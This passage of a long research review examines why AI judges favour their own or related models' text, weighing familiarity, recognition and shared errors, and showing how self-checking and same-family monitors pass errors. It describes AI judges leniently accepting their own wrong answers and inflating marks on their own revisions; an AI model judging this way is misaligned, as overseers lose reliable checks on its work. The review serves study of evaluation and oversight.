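A value of 0 means that the judge's errors do not rise or fall with likelihood. When the judges scored sentences written from database entries, the value was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. For grammar corrections, it was 0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.21 for Llama 2 13B. On the database task, GPT-3.5's bias was stronger for relevance (0.43) than for fluency (0.26). This makes sense if predictable text is usually more fluent, because a judge that rewards predictability would then make fewer mistakes about fluency than about content.

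The score uses the log-probability of the whole text instead of an average per token, so longer texts tend to have lower values. A judge that undervalued long texts would therefore seem to have likelihood bias.

The researchers could not obtain GPT-3.5's probabilities either, so they used Llama 2's. Both studies show that OpenAI's models favoured text that was predictable to a different model. This may be a general preference for ordinary wording, which would not explain self-preference. If text by model A is equally predictable to judges A and B, familiarity does not explain why A favours it more than B does. Familiarity can explain why each judge favours its own text only if that text is more familiar to its author than to other judges.

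### Verdicts from Chatbot Arena

In a study first released in 2024, Wataoka and colleagues tested the hypothesis with the judges' own perplexities. They used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same question. Eight models whose answers appeared in the collection judged the same pairs.

Their measure of self-preference compares how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer and when they prefer the other one. GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (0.945) when people preferred its answer, but in only 118 of 278 (about 0.425) when they preferred the other. The difference, 0.520, was the largest of any judge. In one of the pairs, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 gave its list at once. People and GPT-3.5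 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

However, the measure can give an impartial judge a high score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. If GPT-4 judged every pair correctly, it would agree with 99% of the votes for its own answers but only 32% of the votes against them, because most of those votes would be mistakes. It would score 0.67 without any bias. In the real data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, so this effect probably accounts for some of its 0.520 score. For the same reason, an impartial judge whose own answers usually lose would get a negative score, which may be why three of the small open models scored below zero.

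To study familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair and grouped the pairs by this difference. In each group, they compared how often the judge and people chose the first answer. If predictability affected a judge no more than it affected people, the two rates would change in the same way from group to group. The rate changed more for four of the six open judges (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and OpenAssistant's model) than it did for people. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

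The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, all of the six judges except Dolly and StableLM chose their own answers about as often as other authors' answers. This result is the most direct support for the strict hypothesis, since it suggests that s is close to zero once familiarity is accounted for.

The comparison does not adjust for quality, so it would miss self-preference in a judge that chose its own answers as often as better answers with the same perplexity. The hypothesis also does not easily explain the result for OpenAssistant's model, which gave its own text lower perplexity and favoured predictable text more than people did, yet had a slightly negative self-preference score. The flaw in that score may explain the result, or the effect of familiarity may have been too small to outweigh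 other influences.

The analysis had no perplexities for GPT-4, so it left out the judge with the highest self-preference score and explained only the behaviour of judges with much lower scores. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may favour answers that follow its own policies, such as stating a limitation before answering. GPT-4 could have this preference even if predictability had no influence on its judgements.

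### Four model families judging one another

In a September 2026 study, Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity for every judge they used. The models came from four open families released in 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own text, so the study measures family preference. A judge cannot recognise text from another model in its family as its own, although it might respond to a style they share.

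One simple way to measure family preference is to subtract a judge's average support for other families' answers from its average support for its own family's. An answer gets a support of 1 if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 if the winner changes with the order. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 and other families' answers 0.460, a difference of 0.160. But the other three judges also favoured Qwen's answers, giving them 0.544 on average.

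The average support P from judge j for family c has two parts besides the baseline of one half:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here b reflects how good the whole panel considers a family's answers, and γ is the extra support a particular judge gives them. For family f, the obvious statistic equals 4/3 × (b<sub>f</sub> + γ<sub>ff</sub>), so it mixes quality with preference. Awuni and colleagues instead compare the support that one family's answers receive from different judges. This gives 4/3 × γ<sub>ff</sub>, because answer quality cancels out.

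| Family | Estimated ability | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Obvious statistic | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.190 | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.052 | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.060 | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.182 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The obvious measure of bias correlated at 0.95 with the families' estimated ability. It made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look impartial, although their corrected lifts are the same. On average, an answer gained 6.7 percentage points of support when the judge came from its own family (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Without the Qwen judge, this lift falls to 3.7 points. The judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Each reversed pair counts as half a win for each answer,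 so it adds nothing to the lift even if the judge has a real preference.

Quality might still explain the result if each judge correctly saw merits in answers from its own model family that the other judges missed. To check this, the researchers had two human annotators compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Adding the annotators' verdicts to a regression hardly changed the family effect. This makes quality a less likely explanation, but the annotators agreed on only 266 of the pairs, so they may have missed small differences.

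Familiarity fits the data better, since text from a judge's own family had only about half the perplexity of other families' text. In a regression with controls for quality, style and length, an answer from the judge's family had about 35% higher odds of support (a log-odds coefficient of 0.299). Adding the difference in likelihood between the two answers to the regression reduced this coefficient by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds. Each standard deviation of advantage in likelihood raised the odds of support by about 15%.

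### Why the association does not prove a cause

Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Shared training could make a relative's answers both easier to predict and more appealing to the judge. For example, a judge and a related model may have learned from similar dialogues that a good recipe has numbered steps and ends with a tip. The judge would find such a recipe predictable because it would write one like it, but would rate it highly because its training rewarded that format, not because the recipe was predictable.

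The percentage also depends on the statistical model. In a regression on log-odds, adding a predictor can change another predictor's coefficient even if the two are unrelated, so the drop doesn't measure a causal share. The remaining 39% may also partly reflect familiarity, because the researchers measured likelihood only over the first 400 characters of each answer. If the rest of an answer was also more familiar to a related judge, the family coefficient could include that effect.

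There is stronger evidence of a causal effect in search systems. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) studied retrievers, models that score how relevant a document is to a query. It used two-stage instrumental-variable regression, which estimates a causal effect without a direct experiment. The method needs an instrument, something that changes perplexity but can affect the relevance score only through perplexity. The first stage estimates how much of the variation in perplexity comes from the instrument, and the second tests whether that part predicts the relevance score. Higher perplexity lowered the score. The paper attributes this effect to an overlap between what a model learns from predicting text and what it learns for retrieval.

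The result makes a similar effect in judges more plausible. However, a retriever only matches a document to a query, while a judge can read an instruction, check a claim and reason about it before giving a verdict. The causal conclusion also depends on the instrument affecting the score only through perplexity. If it also changed a document's clarity, for example, the method would wrongly attribute the effect of clarity to perplexity.

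### Comparing familiarity with recognition

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on the same verdicts, using the nine open models among their twelve judges. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge's false-pass rates for its own text and for unrelated text should be equal when both are equally predictable.

For each judge, the researchers sorted all twelve authors' text into quarters by perplexity, then recalculated the ratio within each quarter. Separately, they asked each judge whether it had written each text, and split the judges' own text by the answer. The table gives the pooled ratios with 95% intervals. It omits the higher-perplexity quarters, which contained too little of the judges' own text for reliable results.

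| Text compared | LiveCodeBench (programs) | HealthBench (medical answers) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-perplexity quarter | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) |
| Own text, recognised | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) |
| Own text, not recognised | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

On programs, the judges still favoured their own text within the most predictable quarter. Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that self-preference disappears once perplexity is controlled. But the test is fairly coarse. With twelve authors, a quarter contains the work of about three on average, and the judge's own text may be the most predictable of the three, so some difference in familiarity could remain. On the medical answers and instructions, most of these judges showed little self-preference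 before the control, so the ratios near 1 are weak evidence about its cause.

For programs, splitting the results by whether judges recognised their own text gives a sharper contrast. Judges were 1.88 times as likely to pass a failure in their own text as one in unrelated text when they recognised their text, but only 0.72 times as likely when they did not. This seems to favour recognition over familiarity as the explanation. The two are distinct, since Ackerman and Panickssery found that a small Llama model's claims of authorship had little relation to perplexity.

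But a judge may decide whether it wrote a program by how good the program looks, as Davidson and colleagues suspected. It would then claim the programs whose mistakes it had missed and disown those whose mistakes it had noticed. This would raise the ratio for claimed text and lower it for disowned text, even if recognition had no effect on the verdicts. It would also explain why the ratio for disowned text is well below 1. A judge that doesn't recognise a failing program as its own should treat it like anyone else's, but here the judge was stricter. One could check this explanation by looking at programs by other authors that the judge wrongly claims. If it also passes the failing ones unusually often, true authorship cannot be the reason for its leniency.

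Another test is whether judges favour text from related models, which we would expect if the cause is familiarity but not if it is recognition of their own text. GPT-oss-120B marked failures as passes 8.95 times as often in programs by its relative GPT-5 as in those by unrelated authors, compared with 5.97 times as often in its own. Something other than true authorship must contribute to that leniency, but GPT-5's subtler bugs may be part of the explanation.

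Length complicates both comparisons. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on programs was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own text and 5.32 for the longest. Long programs are probably harder to check, and they may also have lower perplexity per token because earlier lines help to predict later ones. Researchers who control for perplexity but not length could therefore mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

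GPT-5, whose ratio on programs was by far the highest, was not among the nine judges whose probabilities the researchers could measure, so it is unknown how much of its self-preference comes from familiarity. GPT-4, the strongest case of bias in 2024, was also missing from that year's measurements.

### Preferences that perplexity cannot explain

Judges also favour some languages over others, and perplexity seems a natural explanation because models have read far more English than Yoruba. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Judges saw a correct answer and a wrong one, one in English and the other in another language, and were told to ignore the language. Most judges tended to choose the English answer to an English question, whether or not it was correct. The judges had written neither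 answer, so self-preference could not be involved.

The researchers measured the predictability of an answer's content separately from its style. A short test answer can have high perplexity simply because the model would have written a full sentence. They therefore had the judge answer each question in its own style, had GPT-4.1 rewrite both test answers in that style, and measured perplexity only over the words that gave the answer.

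For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge text in many languages, preference had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity between English and Chinese answers. The judge therefore tended to choose the more predictable answer, but differences in perplexity accounted for only about 9 to 16% of the variation in its preferences. Zhou and colleagues then compared two regressions:

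$$y = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\Delta\mathrm{ppl} \qquad\text{and}\qquad y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta\mathrm{ppl} + \gamma_{\text{language}}$$

Here y is the strength of the judge's preference and Δppl is the difference in log perplexity. Adding the language term γ improved the prediction, so perplexity does not explain all of the language bias. The improvement was largest for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese.

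A judge can thus have preferences that its perplexity scores do not explain, even when it knows some of the texts' languages better than others. For example, it may understand Yoruba too poorly to tell whether an answer is right. The size of the remaining effect of language is uncertain, because errors in measuring perplexity would make language look more important than it is. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, since the same idea may take one token in English and several in Yoruba. In addition, the researchers could not check GPT-4.1's rewritten answers by hand.

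### Corrections based on likelihood

Ohi and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing the examples in the judge's prompt. They replaced the original eight random examples with the eight training texts on which the judge had most clearly overrated probable wording or underrated improbable wording, and included the human scores. The number of examples stayed the same, so it could not explain any improvement.

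On the database task, Llama 2's bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02, while its correlation with human scores rose from 0.40 to 0.46. GPT-3.5's bias fell only from 0.38 to 0.32, but its correlation with human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Reducing likelihood bias probably explains only part of these gains, because GPT-3.5's agreement with human scores for fluency rose from 0.41 to 0.55 even though its bias also rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29. The chosen examples may also have taught the judge how people score difficult cases in general. The changes were smaller on grammar corrections.

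For panels of judges, Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on texts that have low perplexity for it. This could reduce favour for familiar text, but it may also reduce the influence of the judge that understands a text best. The researchers propose that high perplexity may mean the judge does not fully understand the subject. On a specialised medical answer, for example, their rule could shift weight from a judge with medical knowledge to judges less familiar with the terms.

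*Perplexity Trap* reports that correcting a retriever's scores during use, without retraining it, reduced the bias. A similar correction for judges would need a good estimate of how much perplexity itself affects the verdict. If predictable answers are also better on average, subtracting the whole association between perplexity and verdict would penalise good writing.

### Separating predictability from quality and style

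Awuni and colleagues identify the direct test as changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. Replacing words with synonyms comes close, but it can also hide who wrote the answer. A better design would use two judges, A and B, and two versions of the same answer, X and Y. The versions would make the same claims and people would rate them equally, but X would be more predictable to judge A and Y more predictable to judge B.

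Suppose judge A chooses X in 57% of such pairs and judge B chooses it in 47%. Their average of 52% could reflect a small advantage in quality or style that influences both judges. That advantage cannot explain the 10-point gap, because both judges compare the same texts. The gap would show that each judge favours the version it finds more predictable.

The gap could still come from taste, since a judge may like the style it tends to write. To separate taste from familiarity, researchers could keep the answers the same and change how familiar the judge is with them. They could train a copy of judge A to predict ordinary documents that contain Y's phrasing, with no ratings or instructions about quality, then check that Y's perplexity had fallen. If the copy chose Y more often than the original did, predictability would be the likely cause. Because any extra training might shift the votes, they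 could train another copy on similar documents without that phrasing as a control.

The same experiment could test whether a judge also favours answers because it wrote them. A model sometimes writes an answer to which it assigns a low probability, and another author sometimes writes one that the model can predict very easily. If two such answers are equally good and equally long, the strict familiarity hypothesis predicts that the model, acting as judge, will choose the other author's. If authorship also matters, the model should choose its own answer more often than perplexity alone predicts.

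## Why a wrong answer can look right to the model that wrote it

If judges favour text they find easy to predict, a model may be especially bad at catching its own mistakes. The argument has four steps:

1. A model writes what it finds probable, so most of its errors are text that it found probable.
2. Other models usually find that text less probable.
3. Judges tend to accept what they find probable.
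4. A model's errors therefore pass its own check more often than they pass another model's.

Models write by choosing probable tokens, so their wrong answers also tend to be probable to them, though usually less so than their right ones. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. It got 75.5% right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher average log-probability 76% of the time. Even so, each wrong answer was usually more probable to the model than any other answer to the same question.

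The perplexity measurements of Awuni and colleagues support the claim that other models, especially those from other families, assign the text a lower probability. However, their figures are for whole answers, not for the errors alone. GPT-5's leniency towards its own failing programs is consistent with the conclusion, but does not show that predictability is the reason.

The claim that judges accept text to which they assign high probability is the weakest part of the argument. Most studies of familiarity tested which of two answers a judge prefers or how high a score it gives, rather than whether it judges an answer to be correct. Kumaran and colleagues tested the claim on errors by showing Gemma each question again with its own answer and asking whether the answer was correct. Gemma labeled 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones as correct.

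The researchers then measured how well an answer's log-probability predicted this verdict, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.668 over all answers but 0.481 among wrong answers. A wrong answer to which Gemma had assigned a high probability was thus no more likely to pass than one with a lower probability. The confidence Gemma had stated when it first answered predicted the verdict better, with a score of 0.737.

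This result counts against the simple version of the argument, at least for short factual answers. But the evidence is limited because every answer was already the model's top choice, which leaves less variation to study. The probability of a short answer also depends on its wording. If a model splits its probability between "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", each looks uncertain even when their combined probability is high.

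Gemma's verdicts seem to depend on something other than the probabilities that produced the answers. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity at the line break after an answer, before the request to check it, to predict which wrong answers would pass. It scored between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the analysis. When Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer and then restored the activity at that line break alone, Gemma regained about 74% of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They compare this to human memory, where a person may fail to recall a fact but still recognise that a suggested answer is wrong.

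### The rival explanation: shared error

A judge may also pass an error because it would make the same one. If it works out the problem and gets the same wrong answer, it will mark that answer as correct. This can happen even without a preference for familiar text, just as a teacher who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will mark "Sydney" as correct in any pupil's handwriting.

In a hypothetical example, model A has answered a question incorrectly. If asked again, A gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while model B gives it 10% of the time. Each model then judges A's answer by solving the problem itself and accepting the answer only if it matches its own. A therefore accepts the wrong answer six times as often as B does, although both follow the same impartial rule.

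Real judges don't always solve the problem again. Let w be the share of cases in which a judge relies on its own solution, m the probability that this solution repeats the error, and a the rate at which the judge passes wrong answers in the remaining cases. Then:

$$P(\text{pass}) = w\,m + (1-w)\,a$$

If w is 0.5 and a is 0.4 for both judges, A, the author, passes the error 50% of the time and B passes it 25% of the time. A is now only twice as likely as B to pass it, because both judges also pass errors for reasons unrelated to the shared error.

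Shared error can explain why a judge favours its own text only if other models make different mistakes. Estimates of how often models make the same mistakes vary widely. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model makes consistently, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options, and one is often especially tempting. On questions like these, a second model would miss many of the same errors as the model that wrote the answer, so self-preference would look small even though both models were checking poorly.

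*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they come from the same developer, have the same architecture or are similar in size. Shared errors could therefore also lead a judge to favor answers from its own model family, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of familiarity by comparing judges from different families.

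The two explanations do make different predictions in some cases:

| Case | Familiarity predicts | Shared error predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is familiar, but the judge would not make the error | The judge often passes it | The judge rejects it |
| The wording is unfamiliar, but the judge would make the error | The judge passes it less often | The judge still passes it |
| The judge first solves the problem without seeing the answer | Fewer errors pass | Little changes |

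Such cases are hard to find among one-word answers, because a model that would give an answer also assigns it a high probability. A longer answer can word the same mistake in many ways.

Kumaran and colleagues ran a test close to the case where an error sounds familiar to the judge but is not one it would make. For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o wrote one plausible wrong answer and one from an unrelated field, and Gemma judged each as a candidate's answer. Gemma's reported sensitivity and bias towards "yes" imply that it accepted about 31% of the plausible answers and fewer than 1% of the unrelated ones. Gemma knew the right answer to most of the trivia questions, so it would have rejected nearly all the wrong answers if it had only checked for a match with its own. Evidently a judge accepts some plausible answers even when it does not share the error. But GPT-4o chose the plausible answers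 for being close in meaning to the correct one, which is not the same as having low perplexity.

Gemma's judgments of its own errors don't fit the strictest form of shared error either. A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer to the same prompt. If Gemma had checked its answers only by solving the questions again this way, it would have accepted all its errors, but it rejected 32% of them.

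For longer answers, both wording and content seem to matter. The judges Mahbub and Feng tested apparently agreed with the content of their own mistakes, but some judges in the study by Roytburg and colleagues favoured their own explanations even over others that reached the same wrong conclusion.

### When solving the problem again does not help

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether a fresh solution helps. Six small open models answered questions about scans and other medical pictures from five collections. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model wrote them or seeing the earlier conversation.

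A statistical model separated three influences on the verdicts: how lenient each judge was in general, how easily each author's errors were accepted by any judge, and whether judge and author were the same. All six judges favoured their own errors, with the odds of accepting a wrong answer between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher if the judge had written it. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

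The adjustments do not remove the problem that led Roytburg and colleagues to use proxy answers, because some of the other models' errors are on questions that the judge can answer. The odds ratios therefore support the argument's conclusion but do not show that familiarity is involved.

Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer was the same as the first or compatible with it. When they used the new answer as the check, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from about 73% to about 90%, averaged over the five collections.

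Shared error predicts this result. If seeing familiar text had been the main cause, hiding the text should have helped. But the researchers ran some evaluation calls without random sampling, which makes a repeated answer more likely. The models were also weak at the task, averaging about 41% accuracy. The result may not hold for stronger models or for text without images.

The models often accepted an answer without much regard for the image. When the researchers replaced each image with the most similar one from the same collection and question type, the models still accepted 66.4% of the answers they had wrongly accepted before. Some of the replacement images may have called for the same answer, but the result suggests that a model sometimes accepts an answer because that answer is a likely reply to that kind of question.

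The models could sometimes detect their own mistakes. In one procedure, a model named a visual detail that would separate its answer from a rival answer, looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and then gave a verdict. With this procedure, the models accepted 39.5% of errors, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. They also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so they were not just rejecting more answers. A model that repeats an error when it solves the whole problem again can therefore sometimes catch that error when it answers a narrower question.

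### Checking by the same model and by another

Many systems use a judge to filter answers, drawing new ones from the author model until the judge accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, calculated how much this would raise accuracy if the author could keep trying. Suppose a share p of its answers is right, and the judge accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The improvement is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the author's original accuracy:

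$$\text{gain} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f} - p$$

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is 73%, a gain of 13 points. If the judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain drops to 3 points. A judge that accepts the model's errors is therefore of little use as a filter, even if it almost never rejects a right answer.

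The main comparison covered 21 chat and reasoning models from four families, on nine benchmarks of maths, logic, puzzles and factual knowledge. The judges reasoned in writing before each verdict, and the prompt presented every solution as a student's. Gains were smallest when judges checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems more often accepted wrong solutions written by themselves or by others in their family, and slightly less often accepted wrong solutions from other families.

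A selection effect could produce much of this pattern, since a better model mostly gets hard questions wrong, while other models also get easy ones wrong. The study is therefore good practical evidence for using a judge from another family, but weaker evidence that judges favour their own solutions.

A second look may achieve little for another reason. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of solutions by the Qwen 3 and DeepSeek reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that these reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves less for a separate check to find. If so, the same model may already have missed any error that remains.

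The gains were also larger for maths, logic and Sudoku than for questions that require factual knowledge. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid without solving the puzzle, but it usually can't check a fact without knowing it. Shared error explains this difference well, because a judge that doesn't have to solve the problem again has less opportunity to repeat the mistake. An easy check might also reduce the effect of a preference for familiar text.

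Lu and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity on twelve of the models. They measured the average log-probability each judge gave to each author's solutions, then subtracted that author's average across all judges to remove the effect of text that is predictable to every model. Judges passed more wrong solutions when the solutions were more predictable to them, and the relationship was about twice as steep between families as within them. This supports the claim that judges accept text to which they assign high probability. But the measure does not remove differences between judges, so a judge that assigns high probabilities and passes most answers would strengthen the correlation. Models whose solutions are predictable to each other may also make the same mistakes.

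Not every stronger model has the most trouble with its own errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check solutions to difficult open-ended maths problems. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions, as the argument predicts. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, not its own, so Gemini's errors may simply have been harder to find. Claude called almost everything correct, so we can learn little about favouritism from its verdicts.

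A judge from another family can make the opposite mistake and reject something correct because it is unfamiliar. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) classified 187 of 1,995 false alarms (9.4%) in reviews by another model as errors arising from the reviewer's own training data. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool specific to the author model did not exist. The classification relied on unvalidated keywords, so the numbers are rough. If judges do treat familiarity as a sign of truth, changing the judge may replace some missed errors with false alarms.

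### Similar mistakes and higher marks

Using a different model as judge may not remove the bias if the two models think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of models by how much their answers to multiple-choice questions agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. For each question x in a set D, they multiply the probabilities that two models give to each option o and add up the products:

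$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o), \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from two independent models that give the correct options the same average probability as the models being compared and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. Suppose two models answer ten-option questions with complete certainty, and both are right on the same half. Their expected agreement is 0.28. κ<sub>p</sub> is 1 if they always choose the same wrong option on the other half, and still 0.31 if they never do, because they fail on the same questions. The measure reflects shared gaps in knowledge as well as identical mistakes.

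Goel and colleagues had nine judge models from 2024 mark, without an answer key, free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. The correlations between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the evaluated model. Shared errors would produce this pattern, because a judge without an answer key tends to mark an answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Similar models may also write in similar ways, so familiarity could contribute to the higher marks. The study did not measure perplexity, so it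 can't rule this out.

The control for accuracy used the multiple-choice results, which may not match the quality of the free-text answers. Goel and colleagues also say they have not shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to a judge without reducing the model's ability.

They also found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* likewise reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. If this trend continues, checks by a different model will catch fewer of the remaining errors, even if no judge prefers its own text.

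### Models that revise their own text

If a model misses a mistake when checking its own text, the mistake can survive repeated attempts to improve that text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, an early study, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, criticise and revise their own work for up to ten rounds. The tasks were translation into English, writing text that had to include certain words, and maths. The procedure kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher mark than the previous version.

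A Yoruba sentence says that the speaker has mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4's translation instead described four rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but left the error about diabetes uncorrected. GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to 0, the highest possible, while the human score stayed at −11.

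Bias here is the model's average mark minus the true mark. A graduate student marked 50 translations from the start and 50 from the tenth round. Between the two sets, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points on a 25-point scale, and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations.

Xu and colleagues describe this as an amplification of self-bias, but keeping only the revisions with higher marks would raise an impartial judge's bias too. Suppose a judge's marks are right on average but vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If it marks eleven equally good drafts and keeps the one with the highest mark, it will overrate that draft by nearly 5 points on average. Selection cannot explain the bias before the first revision. General leniency could, since the models did not mark other authors' translations for comparison.

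Jin and colleagues found a similar problem with newer models. Over five rounds of checking and revising answers about medical images, the models corrected only 1.5–5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the collection. Between 66.9% and 96.0% were still wrong at the end but had been accepted. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

A model that fails to correct its own error may not have noticed it, or may have resisted changing its own text. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested for resistance. They collected four models' drafts that had broken an instruction, such as to write in capitals or include a certain word. For each draft, they found a small edit that, according to a program, corrected the fault without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected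 the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family also accepted or rejected it, but in a new conversation where the prompt called the text a draft response.

| Author model | Drafts | Author's rejection rate | Other model's rejection rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
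| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

Overall, models rejected good edits to their own drafts slightly less often than other models did (95% interval for the difference: −12.9 to +2.7 points). An earlier test with 27 drafts found no difference. The authors explained 38 of their 39 rejections by pointing to a fault in the edit, such as a spoiled rhyme scheme, and the other by saying they preferred the original. These explanations may not reflect what produced the decisions, but there is no sign in the rejection rates that the authors were defending their work.

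This null result is useful because a program decided which edits were good, so no judge's taste could affect the standard. It also agrees with the weak self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found on the same set of instructions. Its main weakness is that strict comparison models could have hidden some of the writing models' resistance to edits. In all four families, the models that wrote the text rejected between 14% and 18% of edits, while the other models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. Guey and Bougault say that they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and they tested no frontier models.

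The experiment also gave the models the correction instead of asking them to find the error. A model may accept a correction it would never have thought of, so the result fits both familiarity and shared error as explanations for missed errors. It counts more directly against the idea that a model favors its own wording, although a small edit leaves most of that wording unchanged. To test whether a model misses more errors in its own writing than other models do, researchers would have to show the same faulty draft, without the edit, to the model that wrote it and several others, and ask each to find what is wrong.

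## What changes when the judge is told or shown that the text is its own

Attribution experiments keep a text the same and change only what the prompt conveys about its author. If the judge's verdict changes, the text's wording and quality cannot be the reason. Experiments that reword an answer can't rule these out, because new wording can change the answer's quality, style and predictability.

Researchers can attribute a text by stating who wrote it, for instance with the words "your own selection", or by placing it in a particular turn of the conversation. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which markers show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the model. Researchers can put any text in the model's turn, and the model then processes it as part of its own earlier output.

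Moving a text from the user's turn to the model's is a less clean test than labelling its author, because the move may also change the text's perplexity. A token's probability depends on everything before it, including the marker that opens the turn, and chat training mostly teaches a model to predict replies, not users' messages. A label adds a few words to the prompt but leaves the text in the same turn, so it probably affects perplexity less.

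### Labels on identical selections

The blind experiment by Chae and colleagues, which found no self-preference after adjustment, was the first half of a study of labels. It used 200 one-sentence constraints on a story's events, characters, setting or style. Each of ten models chose the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and repeated the task for a total of 30 selections. The models wrote no stories, so their selections contained none of their own phrasing. Their choices still differed enough that a simple classifier, which compared each selection with the five most similar ones, identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

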